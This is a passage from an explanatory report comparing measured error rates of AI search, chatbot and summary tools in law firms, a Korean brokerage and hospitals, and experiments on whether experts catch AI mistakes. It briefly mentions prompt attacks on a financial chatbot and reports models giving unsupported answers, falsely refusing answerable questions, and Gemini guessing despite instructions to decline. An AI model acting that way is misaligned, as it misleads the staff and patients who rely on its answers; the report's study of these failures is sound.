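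In its reply, LexisNexis narrowed its promise to say that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. It wrote that it was not promising perfection and that lawyers should always check citations without a link. It also advertised the study as proof that its product beat its competitor's.

LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations means only that each link opens a real document, which may not support the answer. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by a different judge. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. The promise covers invented cases, which judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing, but not errors like this one, which take longer to find.

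### Whether general tools have caught up

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found that by July 2025 ChatGPT was about as accurate as three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, gave all four tools 200 questions from US law firms and later discarded one as faulty. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing where they came from.

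| | Accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal AI tools | 78–81% | 74–78% for all four AI products |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 74–78% for all four AI products |
| Lawyers | Lower than every AI product | 69% |

The overall score gives accuracy a weight of 50%, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The gap between the specialist tools and ChatGPT had nearly closed on accuracy but remained wider on source quality, where the specialist tools scored six points higher on average. One reason the gap narrowed is that ChatGPT now searched the web by default, while GPT-4 in the Stanford test had nothing to search.

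Like the scores for PwC's chatbot, these scores can't be converted into error rates, because graders could give partial credit. Partial credit may also have rewarded guessing. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it often said so and then answered from memory, and some of these answers earned points.

The lawyers scored low partly because they tended to give short answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer. However, they received fewer zeros than the AI products, and a regulated firm may prefer brief, correct answers to fuller ones that are occasionally worthless. Nearly all participants did worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these questions were 14 points lower on average, though there were only 14 of them.

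Vals AI's published results did not include the market leaders. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor did so after taking part, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores probably make specialist tools look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

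The Stanford results also do not cover the current products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel in August 2025, both after the tests. People still quote the old rates. For example, *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) uses the range of 17% to 33% as evidence about commercial legal tools, two and a half years after the Stanford researchers collected most of the answers.

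General models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still make many mistakes on legal questions. In Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which has 262 questions on US immigration law, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score in late October 2026, at 75%. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

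### Questions the documents could not answer

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) audits document-search products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai and shows that they behave differently when the answer isn't in their documents. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, so they have a stake in the result, but they released their code, the products' answers and every grade for others to check.

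The audit used 1,000 trivia questions and one web document for each. A check of the documents showed that 18 didn't contain the answer. These gaps were accidental, but the audit kept them to test whether a product would decline to answer. Each question was asked three times, and three AI models graded the answers.

| Product | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
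|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% | 2% | 3% | 22% |
| Google Gemini | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | 98% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 87% | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 29% | 55% | 16% | Not applicable |

Access to documents made by far the largest difference, reducing wrong answers from 55% to 2–3%. Gemini was the most accurate of the three products, but it also answered in 53 of 54 attempts at questions its documents couldn't answer. OpenAI's product answered in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9, but with only 18 distinct questions, that difference is too small to rank one above the other.

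In the published counts, 29 of the 74 answers that the three products gave without support were false (39%). Guesses about a firm's internal rules would probably be wrong more often. Under the second section's invented assumptions, the search fails for 10% of questions and 80% of guesses are wrong. A product that guessed as often as Gemini would then answer 7.8% of all questions wrongly because of failed searches, compared with 1.3% for one that guessed as rarely as CustomGPT.ai's product.

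CustomGPT.ai's cautious product declined about 10% of the questions that its documents could answer, usually because its search had returned nothing. When Do Rosario and colleagues subtracted four points for each wrong or unsupported answer, OpenAI's product came first and their own came last of the three. With a nine-point penalty, theirs ranked above Gemini. Their headline result used the four-point penalty, which was less favorable to their product, so they presumably did not choose the penalty to rig the test.

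However, the researchers instructed the OpenAI and Google products to decline when the documents had no answer, and found out afterwards that their own product had never received this instruction. Gemini guessed almost every time despite the instruction. It was running one of Google's cheaper models with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold for a stronger configuration.

Excluding the 18 unanswerable questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited a document, and all of Gemini's had retrieved text attached. OpenAI's product didn't provide comparable data. Nearly every Gemini answer had text attached, right or wrong, so the Gemini figure doesn't help much to explain what causes errors. It does show that an employee can't tell whether an answer is right by checking whether it has a source.

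### Whether medical references support the answer

In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues at Stanford measured how often the sources that models cite fail to support their answers. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and used an automatic checker to compare each statement in the answers with the sources cited for it. Doctors' assessments supported the checker's results.

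Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements weren't fully supported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one of them. If those statements had been spread evenly, most answers with several statements would have contained one. They must therefore have been concentrated in some answers, which had little support from their sources.

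These figures measure how much a hospital could rely on the references when checking an answer. A doctor who can't find a dose in the cited article has to start the search again. The figures are not error rates, because an unsupported medical statement may still be true, and the models tested are now old.

### Applying an audit to a firm's own use

Auditors tend to choose hard questions because easy ones would reveal few differences between products. Magesh and colleagues did this deliberately, and they state that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. Their results are strong evidence against a claim that a product never hallucinates, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it. But only the vendors know which questions lawyers usually ask, so outsiders can't easily estimate the everyday rate.

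Auditors have to guess why a tool gave a wrong answer. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages it had passed to the model. When Lexis+ AI applied a tax court case to a bankruptcy question, the model may have ignored a crucial passage or never received it. The difference matters to the vendor, which has to decide what to fix, but less to a customer, who usually can't change the model or the search.

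Products often change faster than auditors can publish. The first round of Stanford tests ended on 22 April 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool later that month. The company said this version fixed many of the problems, but the study can't confirm this. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, and each covers particular tools on particular tasks. This makes it hard to tell whether the field is improving or a later test was easier.

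A firm could avoid much of this problem by keeping a private set of questions and retesting the product whenever the vendor changes it. About 16,000 product queries and 33,000 automatic grades cost do Rosario and colleagues under $900, but expert grading costs far more. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing an AI product without developing concrete measures of its benefits, because checking the answers took so much work.

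## Error rates measured in deployed systems

To measure how often employees get a wrong answer in an ordinary week, someone has to check the answers a tool gives its users. An audit can't show this rate. A Korean financial service and several hospitals have published such checks. None covered every answer, and they differ in who checked the answers and what counted as an error.

The tools also do different jobs. The Korean service answers questions, some of the hospital tools only summarise patient records, and others do both, depending on what the user types. A summary of a hospital stay may contain sixty claims, compared with one or two in a short answer, so it has far more chances to include an error.

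### A Korean financial chatbot

Cho and colleagues, who built the Korean benchmark of planted errors, also report a field test of a chatbot in use at a Korean financial company. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 (42%). They flagged hallucinations, answers that needed trimming, answers from outdated documents, and poor handling of prompt attacks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations.

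If the same share of all the flagged answers were hallucinations, the rate for the whole test would be

960 × (224 / 434) ≈ 495, and 495 / 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

The experts also sorted the 224 hallucinations by type. The last column below spreads the 21.9% over the types in the same proportions:

| Type of hallucination | Confirmed cases | Share of cases | Estimated share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
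| Details or opinions the documents don't support | 82 | 37% | 8.0% |
| False acceptance | 65 | 29% | 6.3% |
| Contradicts the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20% | 4.4% |
| Doesn't address the question | 21 | 9% | 2.1% |
| False refusal | 11 | 5% | 1.1% |

Made-up details were the largest group, with 73 cases, and wrong numbers accounted for 22. Without the false refusals, which most definitions of hallucination leave out, the estimate falls to 20.8%.

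The types of hallucination differed sharply between the field test and the laboratory. When Cho and colleagues gave two general models the questions from their benchmark, false refusals made up two-thirds of the hallucinations, and unsupported, contradictory or irrelevant content made up 12%. In the field test, these shares were 5% and 66%. A company that relied on the benchmark results would have concentrated on false refusals instead of the content errors that were more common in the field. Some of the difference may come from assessors missing false refusals, which look the same as correct ones to anyone who doesn't search the documents. The models and their settings probably differed too.

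The 21.9% estimate is reliable only if the 434 inspected answers were typical of the 960 flagged answers. The description of the test doesn't include how the experts picked them. If they picked at random, the sampling error would be only about two percentage points in either direction. If they started with the answers that looked most like hallucinations, the true rate could be much lower. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 flagged answers were hallucinations, and 33.1% if all of them were.

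The estimate also treats the 1,305 unflagged answers as free of hallucinations. An assessor who doesn't open the source could easily miss a plausible but wrong number. If 5% of the unflagged answers contained missed hallucinations, that would add 65 cases and raise the rate to 24.8%. The experts could have checked for missed hallucinations by inspecting about 200 unflagged answers, a small number compared with the 2,265 answers the assessors had already read.

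Cho and colleagues also don't specify whether staff or customers asked these questions. They call the test internal, which suggests staff, but they also say the cases contain user interactions that they can't release. The prompt attacks suggest that some people were trying to break the chatbot. If so, ordinary users would probably see fewer errors.

The compliance officer's "four years", taken from the 2021 policy, would probably not count towards the 21.9%, because Cho and colleagues list outdated documents as a separate kind of error. It would be counted in the 42%, which also includes answers that were merely too long. A manager at the brokerage who wanted to know how many answers could mislead someone would need a figure between the two, which the published counts don't include.

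### Hospital tools checked by a second model

Stanford Medicine has built a chat window, ChatEHR, into its electronic health record, the software that holds each patient's file. A doctor opens a file, chooses which document types and dates to include, and types a request. ChatEHR passes all the selected records to the model, in several parts if they are too long, instead of searching for a few relevant passages. The model is instructed to use only those records and to explain when they don't contain the answer.

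The hospital opened the tool to about 7,000 doctors and other clinicians in September 2025, after a pilot. When Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) described the launch in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users. By mid-January 2026, 1,450 clinicians were using it, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). Shah and colleagues count 23,000 sessions in the first three months but also 16,427 conversations, although they define the two as the same thing. The 23,000 may be a count of the model's replies, since they report 23,633 of those.

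#### Why benchmarks were not enough

Stanford had used a collection of medical benchmarks to help choose its models. Shah and colleagues found that Stanford couldn't use benchmarks to monitor the chat window, because nobody could predict what users would ask. The requests in the logs fell into 849 groups. Only ten of the twenty most common groups matched any of the collection's 121 medical tasks.

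Stanford also runs seven automations, which ask the same question of many records, such as whether a patient might be suitable for hospice care. The hospital can check these fixed tasks against a set of cases with known answers, and rerun the cases whenever the model changes. With an open chat window, it has to look at what people asked and then work out how to check the replies.

#### The estimate for ChatEHR

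The researchers measured errors in summaries, the most common medical task. They took a 10% sample of conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025, in which an automatic classifier, GPT-4.1, had identified 719 summaries. A program cut each summary into 500-character pieces and found up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record supported every clinically relevant fact in the piece.

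Shah and colleagues then sorted the unsupported facts into two groups. They called a statement a hallucination if nothing in the record supported it, such as an undocumented procedure, and an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record had 3.5. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Both count as hallucinations in this report, for a total of 2.33 per summary.

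Half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four. During the pilot in July 2025, the same method had found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. A manual review of the pilot's errors found that many involved events in the wrong order, confused numbers or the wrong person. In others, the model had misread the overall plan of care, for example by mistaking an investigation of the lungs for one of the heart.

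None of this covers ChatEHR's answers to questions, although 42% of requests were questions and only 31% asked for a summary. For questions, the hospital has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which about 5% of users gave. Users gave a thumbs-up to 77% of the answers they rated and 67% of the summaries they rated.

The sample may also have missed some of the summaries. Clinicians agreed with GPT-4.1's sorting of requests only about 70% of the time. Its instructions were to sort by wording, so "What is this patient's medical history?" counted as a question even though the reply would be a summary. The published instructions also include an example that puts a request for a discharge summary under "text classification". That may be a misprint, but if the classifier used that example, some discharge summaries were probably never checked.

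#### How far to trust the checker

The biggest uncertainty is the checker's accuracy, since Shah and colleagues give neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for it on ChatEHR's summaries. Researchers at Duke University compared a similar checker with human judgement, on a very small scale. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a tool that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. In a pilot in late 2025, 213 people sent the tool 6,641 requests, more than half of them for broad summaries or reviews of a patient's file.

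The published error counts come from 70 trial tasks, not actual requests. Senior doctors designed the tasks to resemble real work. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge, the researchers found 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, or about 0.7 unsupported claims per output. Two-thirds of the outputs had none.

They then checked every claim in five outputs by hand. GPT-4.1 had accepted 170 claims, all correctly. It had flagged 17, but the patients' records supported 11 of those. Two of the remaining six were true but lacked a proper citation. The other errors included outdated information that newer notes contradicted, the same kind of mistake as the brokerage tool's "four years".

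If Stanford's checker were wrong as often as Duke's, ChatEHR's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8. This estimate is rough because Stanford used a different model as the judge. The five outputs at Duke were also unusual in containing a third of all the flags from the 70 tasks. The checker may have been more accurate on the other outputs, or it may have missed errors there that nobody looked for.

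The Duke trial also compared work done with the tool to work done without it, which is rare in this literature. Twenty people completed the tasks, half the time with Scout and half with the health record alone. Senior doctors, who didn't know which work had been done with Scout, scored it for accuracy from 0 to 10. Work done with Scout scored 0.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and took 38% less time. Participants had instructions to verify what Scout gave them, so the scores measure the tool and its user together.

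#### Epic's summaries in seven hospitals

Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, sells its own summary tool, IP Insights. Bodanki and colleagues posted an evaluation of the tool in a seven-hospital system as a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026. The figures below come from a Yesil Science blog post about that evaluation, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

The researchers collected 706 summaries. They used 30 to develop an automatic checker and five to validate it, then ran it on the other 671. The checker split these into 40,452 units, each roughly a single fact, and flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven per summary (about 4,770 in total).

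In the five validation summaries, the checker agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. That agreement should be compared with the 88% that a checker that flagged nothing would have achieved if about 12% of units were hallucinated. Assuming the same pattern held elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be closer to 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and closer to 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to represent the patients of seven hospitals.

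The tool drew on only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, on average. The 11.79% figure doesn't count omissions, so it doesn't reflect any important information the tool missed in the other notes. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 pairs. Regenerating a summary may therefore introduce new errors as well as remove some.

The checker flagged about seven units per summary, so even if half of its flags were wrong, clinicians would still have three or four real errors to find in each one. Even so, 46% of the clinicians in an accompanying survey felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification.

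### Errors that doctors reported

A doctor who knows the patient can recognise mistakes that a program would miss, including mistakes about things that are not in the record. But doctors report only the mistakes they notice and have time to write down.

Another Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, drafted discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. For ten weeks from August 2025, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email every morning and could use or ignore them, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two.

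The 2% figure is low partly because the physicians counted inaccuracies separately from inventions. Counting both, between 20% and 22% of the summaries contained a hallucination as this report defines it, depending on how many had both. Finding inventions in two summaries out of 100 is compatible with a true invention rate between 0.2% and 7%.

The 100 summaries weren't a random sample. The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the tool's text in 219 of them. They gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't. If they left some summaries unused because the text was poor, the count omits most of the errors in those summaries.

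The most serious problem the physicians reported was an omission. One summary stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drugs were to prevent an unrelated problem. A physician rated this as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers later judged it to pose no risk. The physicians rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm.

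Busy users' impressions can be inaccurate. These physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. Stanford suggests that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one. A draft that feels easy to revise may also get less scrutiny, though the pilot didn't test this.

The hospital kept using MedAgentBrief after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favor of a similar tool from its health-record supplier. The pilot's error rates don't apply to the new tool, so the hospital would have to measure that tool's error rates separately.

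Omissions also outnumbered false information in an earlier test at the University of California, San Diego. In 2024, before the hospital system deployed one of Epic's first summary tools, ten physicians tried it on recent patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians' comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One of the five errors described a severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

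That tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, so it often had room for just a few notes. Users complained about the limit 27 times. Current models can take in far more text, but that alone may not solve the problem, as the 5.8% figure for Epic's newer tool suggests. Kahl and colleagues also found that the physicians rated some summaries positively and then described faults in the comments, so a hospital that collected only ratings would have counted those summaries as good.

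#### The Louvain chatbot

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital linked to the University of Louvain, runs a chatbot inside its Epic health record. The chatbot retrieves patient notes, hospital procedures and medical literature, and lists its sources beside each answer. Doctors use it to ask questions and get summaries. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, gives the full list of feedback from a one-month pilot, which shows how such ratings come about.

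The 28 doctors in the pilot rated 47 of the 815 answers available for rating, 22 of them negatively. They labelled only one answer a hallucination. It said the patient's doctors were considering palliative care, which the notes didn't mention. The doctor who reported it added that the statement was true. The brokerage tool made the same kind of error when it gave "six years" without a source.

The doctors rated 47 of the 815 answers. They labelled one as a hallucination, two as factual errors, three as misunderstandings and six as omissions. One doctor gave an answer a thumbs-up and no error label, but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. The one labelled hallucination is 0.1% of all answers and 2% of rated answers. Neither figure measures the error rate, because nobody systematically checked the other 768 answers.

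After the pilot, the hospital opened the chatbot to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. They rated fewer than 1% of the answers, down from 5.8% in the pilot. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that someone was watching. At Duke, users rated 4% of Scout's answers.

This kind of count includes a wrong answer only if the user notices and reports it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, users notice half of those, and they report one in five of the errors they notice. The hospital will hear about five errors and might conclude that its tool is wrong 0.5% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The count could also fall from month to month just because people got tired of reporting. Griot and colleagues suggest checking a systematic sample of conversations, or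 having a second model look for unsafe answers.

Complaints are still useful for finding faults to fix, including some that an overall error rate wouldn't point to. A doctor in Brussels noticed that the chatbot seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology results, which the system turned out not to have indexed correctly.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Tool | What the checked output was | Who or what judged it | How it was selected | Published result |
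|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean financial chatbot | Answers to questions | Human assessors, then experts | 2,265 field-test answers, with 434 of the 960 flagged ones inspected | 21.9% of answers (estimate) |
| ChatEHR, Stanford | Summaries only, though the tool also answers questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 719 summaries from a 10% sample | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary |
| Scout, Duke | Answers and summaries | GPT-4.1 | 70 trial tasks, not live requests | 0.38 hallucinations and 0.34 inaccuracies per output |
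| Epic IP Insights | Summaries | Automatic checker | 671 summaries, or 40,452 units | 11.79% of units |
| MedAgentBrief, Stanford | Summaries | Physicians on the unit | 100 summaries that drew feedback | 2% with hallucinations, 20% with inaccuracies |
| Louvain chatbot, pilot | Answers and summaries | Doctors who chose to rate | 47 of 815 answers | One answer labelled a hallucination |

The Korean chatbot's error rate in the table is about twice that of Epic's tool, but the two can't be compared directly because the Korean rate is per answer and Epic's is per unit. If each unit had an 11.79% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer made up of two units would contain an error 22% of the time, which is almost exactly the Korean figure. At the same rate, nearly every sixty-unit summary would contain at least one error. The Epic result could therefore be reported as 12% of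 units, seven errors per summary or almost 100% of summaries, and the choice would affect how the Korean chatbot compares.

Converting the error rates to the same unit would make them only slightly easier to compare. ChatEHR's summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations in Stanford's narrow sense, so at most 73% of them contained any. The figure for MedAgentBrief is 2%. A program checked ChatEHR's summaries by comparing each piece with up to 200 pieces of the record, and it may have raised many false alarms. Physicians judged MedAgentBrief while looking after patients, and they may have missed many hallucinations. The true gap could therefore be large or small.

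Results also depend on how difficult the task is. In 2024, before it launched ChatEHR, Stanford tried out two other summary tools. Reviewers found two-thirds of the summaries for one clinic's new patients usable, but only one-eighth of the draft summaries of nurses' shifts.

A comparison over time is easier to interpret if the method stays the same. At Stanford, unsupported claims per summary fell from 2.49 to 2.33, measured with the same checker and definitions on the same tool. But the users changed between the pilot and the launch, and they may have asked for different kinds of summary.

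A brokerage that wants to know how often its own tool misleads staff can learn more from checking a random sample of the tool's logged answers than from any rate in the table. The sample should include refusals and answers that nobody complained about, and the checkers need to read the current policies, not just the passages the tool retrieved. If they checked 300 answers and found 15 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. That is precise enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from one like the Korean chatbot's 22%, but not to show that a new version has cut the rate from 5% to 4%.

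## Experiments on expert review

Most of the error rates so far describe a tool's answers before anyone checks them. The harm from wrong answers also depends on whether someone catches them in time. Experts can review a tool before staff start using it, check each answer it gives, or check a sample of old answers later. Legal duties to verify, such as those on American lawyers, mostly concern checking each answer, as do most of the experiments.

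### Before use and afterwards

The software company SAP relied heavily on experts while building a chatbot to answer employees' questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*). The experts compiled about 48,000 questions with approved answers and the policy articles behind them. They also corrected the logs of earlier versions, in which a simple program had matched some 41,000 real questions to the approved ones. Each time the developers revised the model's instructions, the experts judged between 10 and 100 sample answers, and the developers fixed the main faults before the next round. The models are long out of date, but a firm could still work with experts this way.

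SAP's best search method put the expected article first for only 22% of test questions, and the experts also helped explain why. Many of the articles were near-copies that differed only in the region or type of employee they covered, so an article counted as wrong could still contain the answer. It could also contain the rule for another country, which is why the developers added filters for each employee's region and employment status.

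This kind of work is efficient because one correction can prevent many errors. If an expert at the brokerage removes the 2021 records policy from the collection, the tool can no longer take "four years" from it. A reviewer who checks answers one by one has to notice the error every time. Pre-approved answers, as in RAL2M, take this approach furthest, but experts can't foresee every question.

Checking old answers can show which errors keep coming back, though it comes too late for anyone who has already acted on them. Doctors at Duke University check the output of Scout, a record-search tool, for each new kind of task, and they also check samples from daily use. According to Gao and colleagues, the checked cases go into a growing reference collection, which the hospital can use to retest Scout whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

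### Whether reviewers notice errors

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, directly measured how often doctors catch errors in AI-written replies. Twenty primary-care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor fixed all four.

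Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: one draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 65% of the doctors, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in. A firm that takes an edit as proof of review would count those replies as checked.

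No real patient was at risk, so the doctors may have taken less care than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which gave the doctors plenty of reason to be suspicious. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the patients. About 70% of participants looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

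Doctors given error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose suggestions included planted errors. The errors appeared in only three of the second group's six cases, so their effect on those cases was larger than the difference between the averages. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the second group got about 62% of the altered ones right.

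The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Some of the misled doctors might have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone. The trial does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to make bad advice harmless.

Aviation researchers were the first to describe this undue trust in machines, or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose influential analysis is summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attribute it to limited attention. People with several tasks attend to the ones that seem likely to go wrong, so they pay less attention to a machine that is usually right.

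Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts in their experiment made the doctors less alert to errors in the other four. If so, a reliable tool may be harder to review than a poor one, and a tool that is wrong 2% of the time might get even less scrutiny. Their experiment didn't vary the error rate, so it can't show how large this effect is.

Experience helps, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

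| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see little reason to assign the most experienced person to review. However, reading a mammogram takes more judgement than looking up a rule, and the suggestions gave no source that a radiologist could check. Wrong suggestions might do less harm where the reviewer can read the relevant policy.

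### When a draft looks finished

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries of each of 100 stays at the hospital system NYU Langone. The patient's own doctors wrote one, and a tool from the health-record software company Epic, running on OpenAI models from 2023, wrote the other. Ten residents (doctors in training), who didn't know which summaries were AI-written, spent ten minutes reading each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

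Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written them. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in false statements. The doctors' version had fewer in 52 and the AI version had fewer in 19. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. They rated the AI versions as more complete and the two versions as about equal overall.

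*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links the extra errors to people's trust in polished AI text. But the residents could have deferred to the AI only if they guessed which summaries it had written. A simpler explanation is that hurried readers find fewer reasons to stop when a text looks finished. If so, labeling summaries "written by AI" may not help much. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors to begin with. The senior doctors saw only the edited versions, so their ratings don't show how many errors the residents had removed.

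Some errors are much easier to spot than others. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each wrote a note from that draft, and all but the least experienced deleted the fabrication. The audit also found six omissions, but the doctors often made the same ones themselves. When the six wrote notes on those patients by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes.

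### What a linked source does to the reader

In response to its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from, which should make checking quicker. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to verify independently.

However, a link to a source can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors in dermatology who used CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to its sources. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed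 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended on how they had judged its sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

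The sources were generally a useful guide to whether CORA was right. It was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the sources found at least one supportive, compared with 66% of the others. But when CORA was wrong and its sources seemed to support its answer, the doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random. Doctors already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, so the sources may have caused less of the switching than the table suggests.

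The danger is probably greater at the brokerage. The dermatologists in the lower row had worked out the right answer before they saw the wrong one. The compliance officer asks the tool because she doesn't know the retention period, so she has no answer of her own to compare with "four years" and a link to a policy that confirms it. A link makes the three-year error easy for her to catch, because it opens a policy on emails. For her to catch the four-year error, the tool would also have to show that a newer policy exists.

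*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with images explaining it.

### What a checklist adds

Reviewers may also miss errors because they aren't looking for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, to judge answers about their own papers. Each scientist wrote 12 questions on three papers, and a retrieval tool built on an older open model answered them. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a list of questions about specific types of error.

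| Type of error | Scientists who noticed it unaided | Scientists who noticed it with the list |
|---|---|---|
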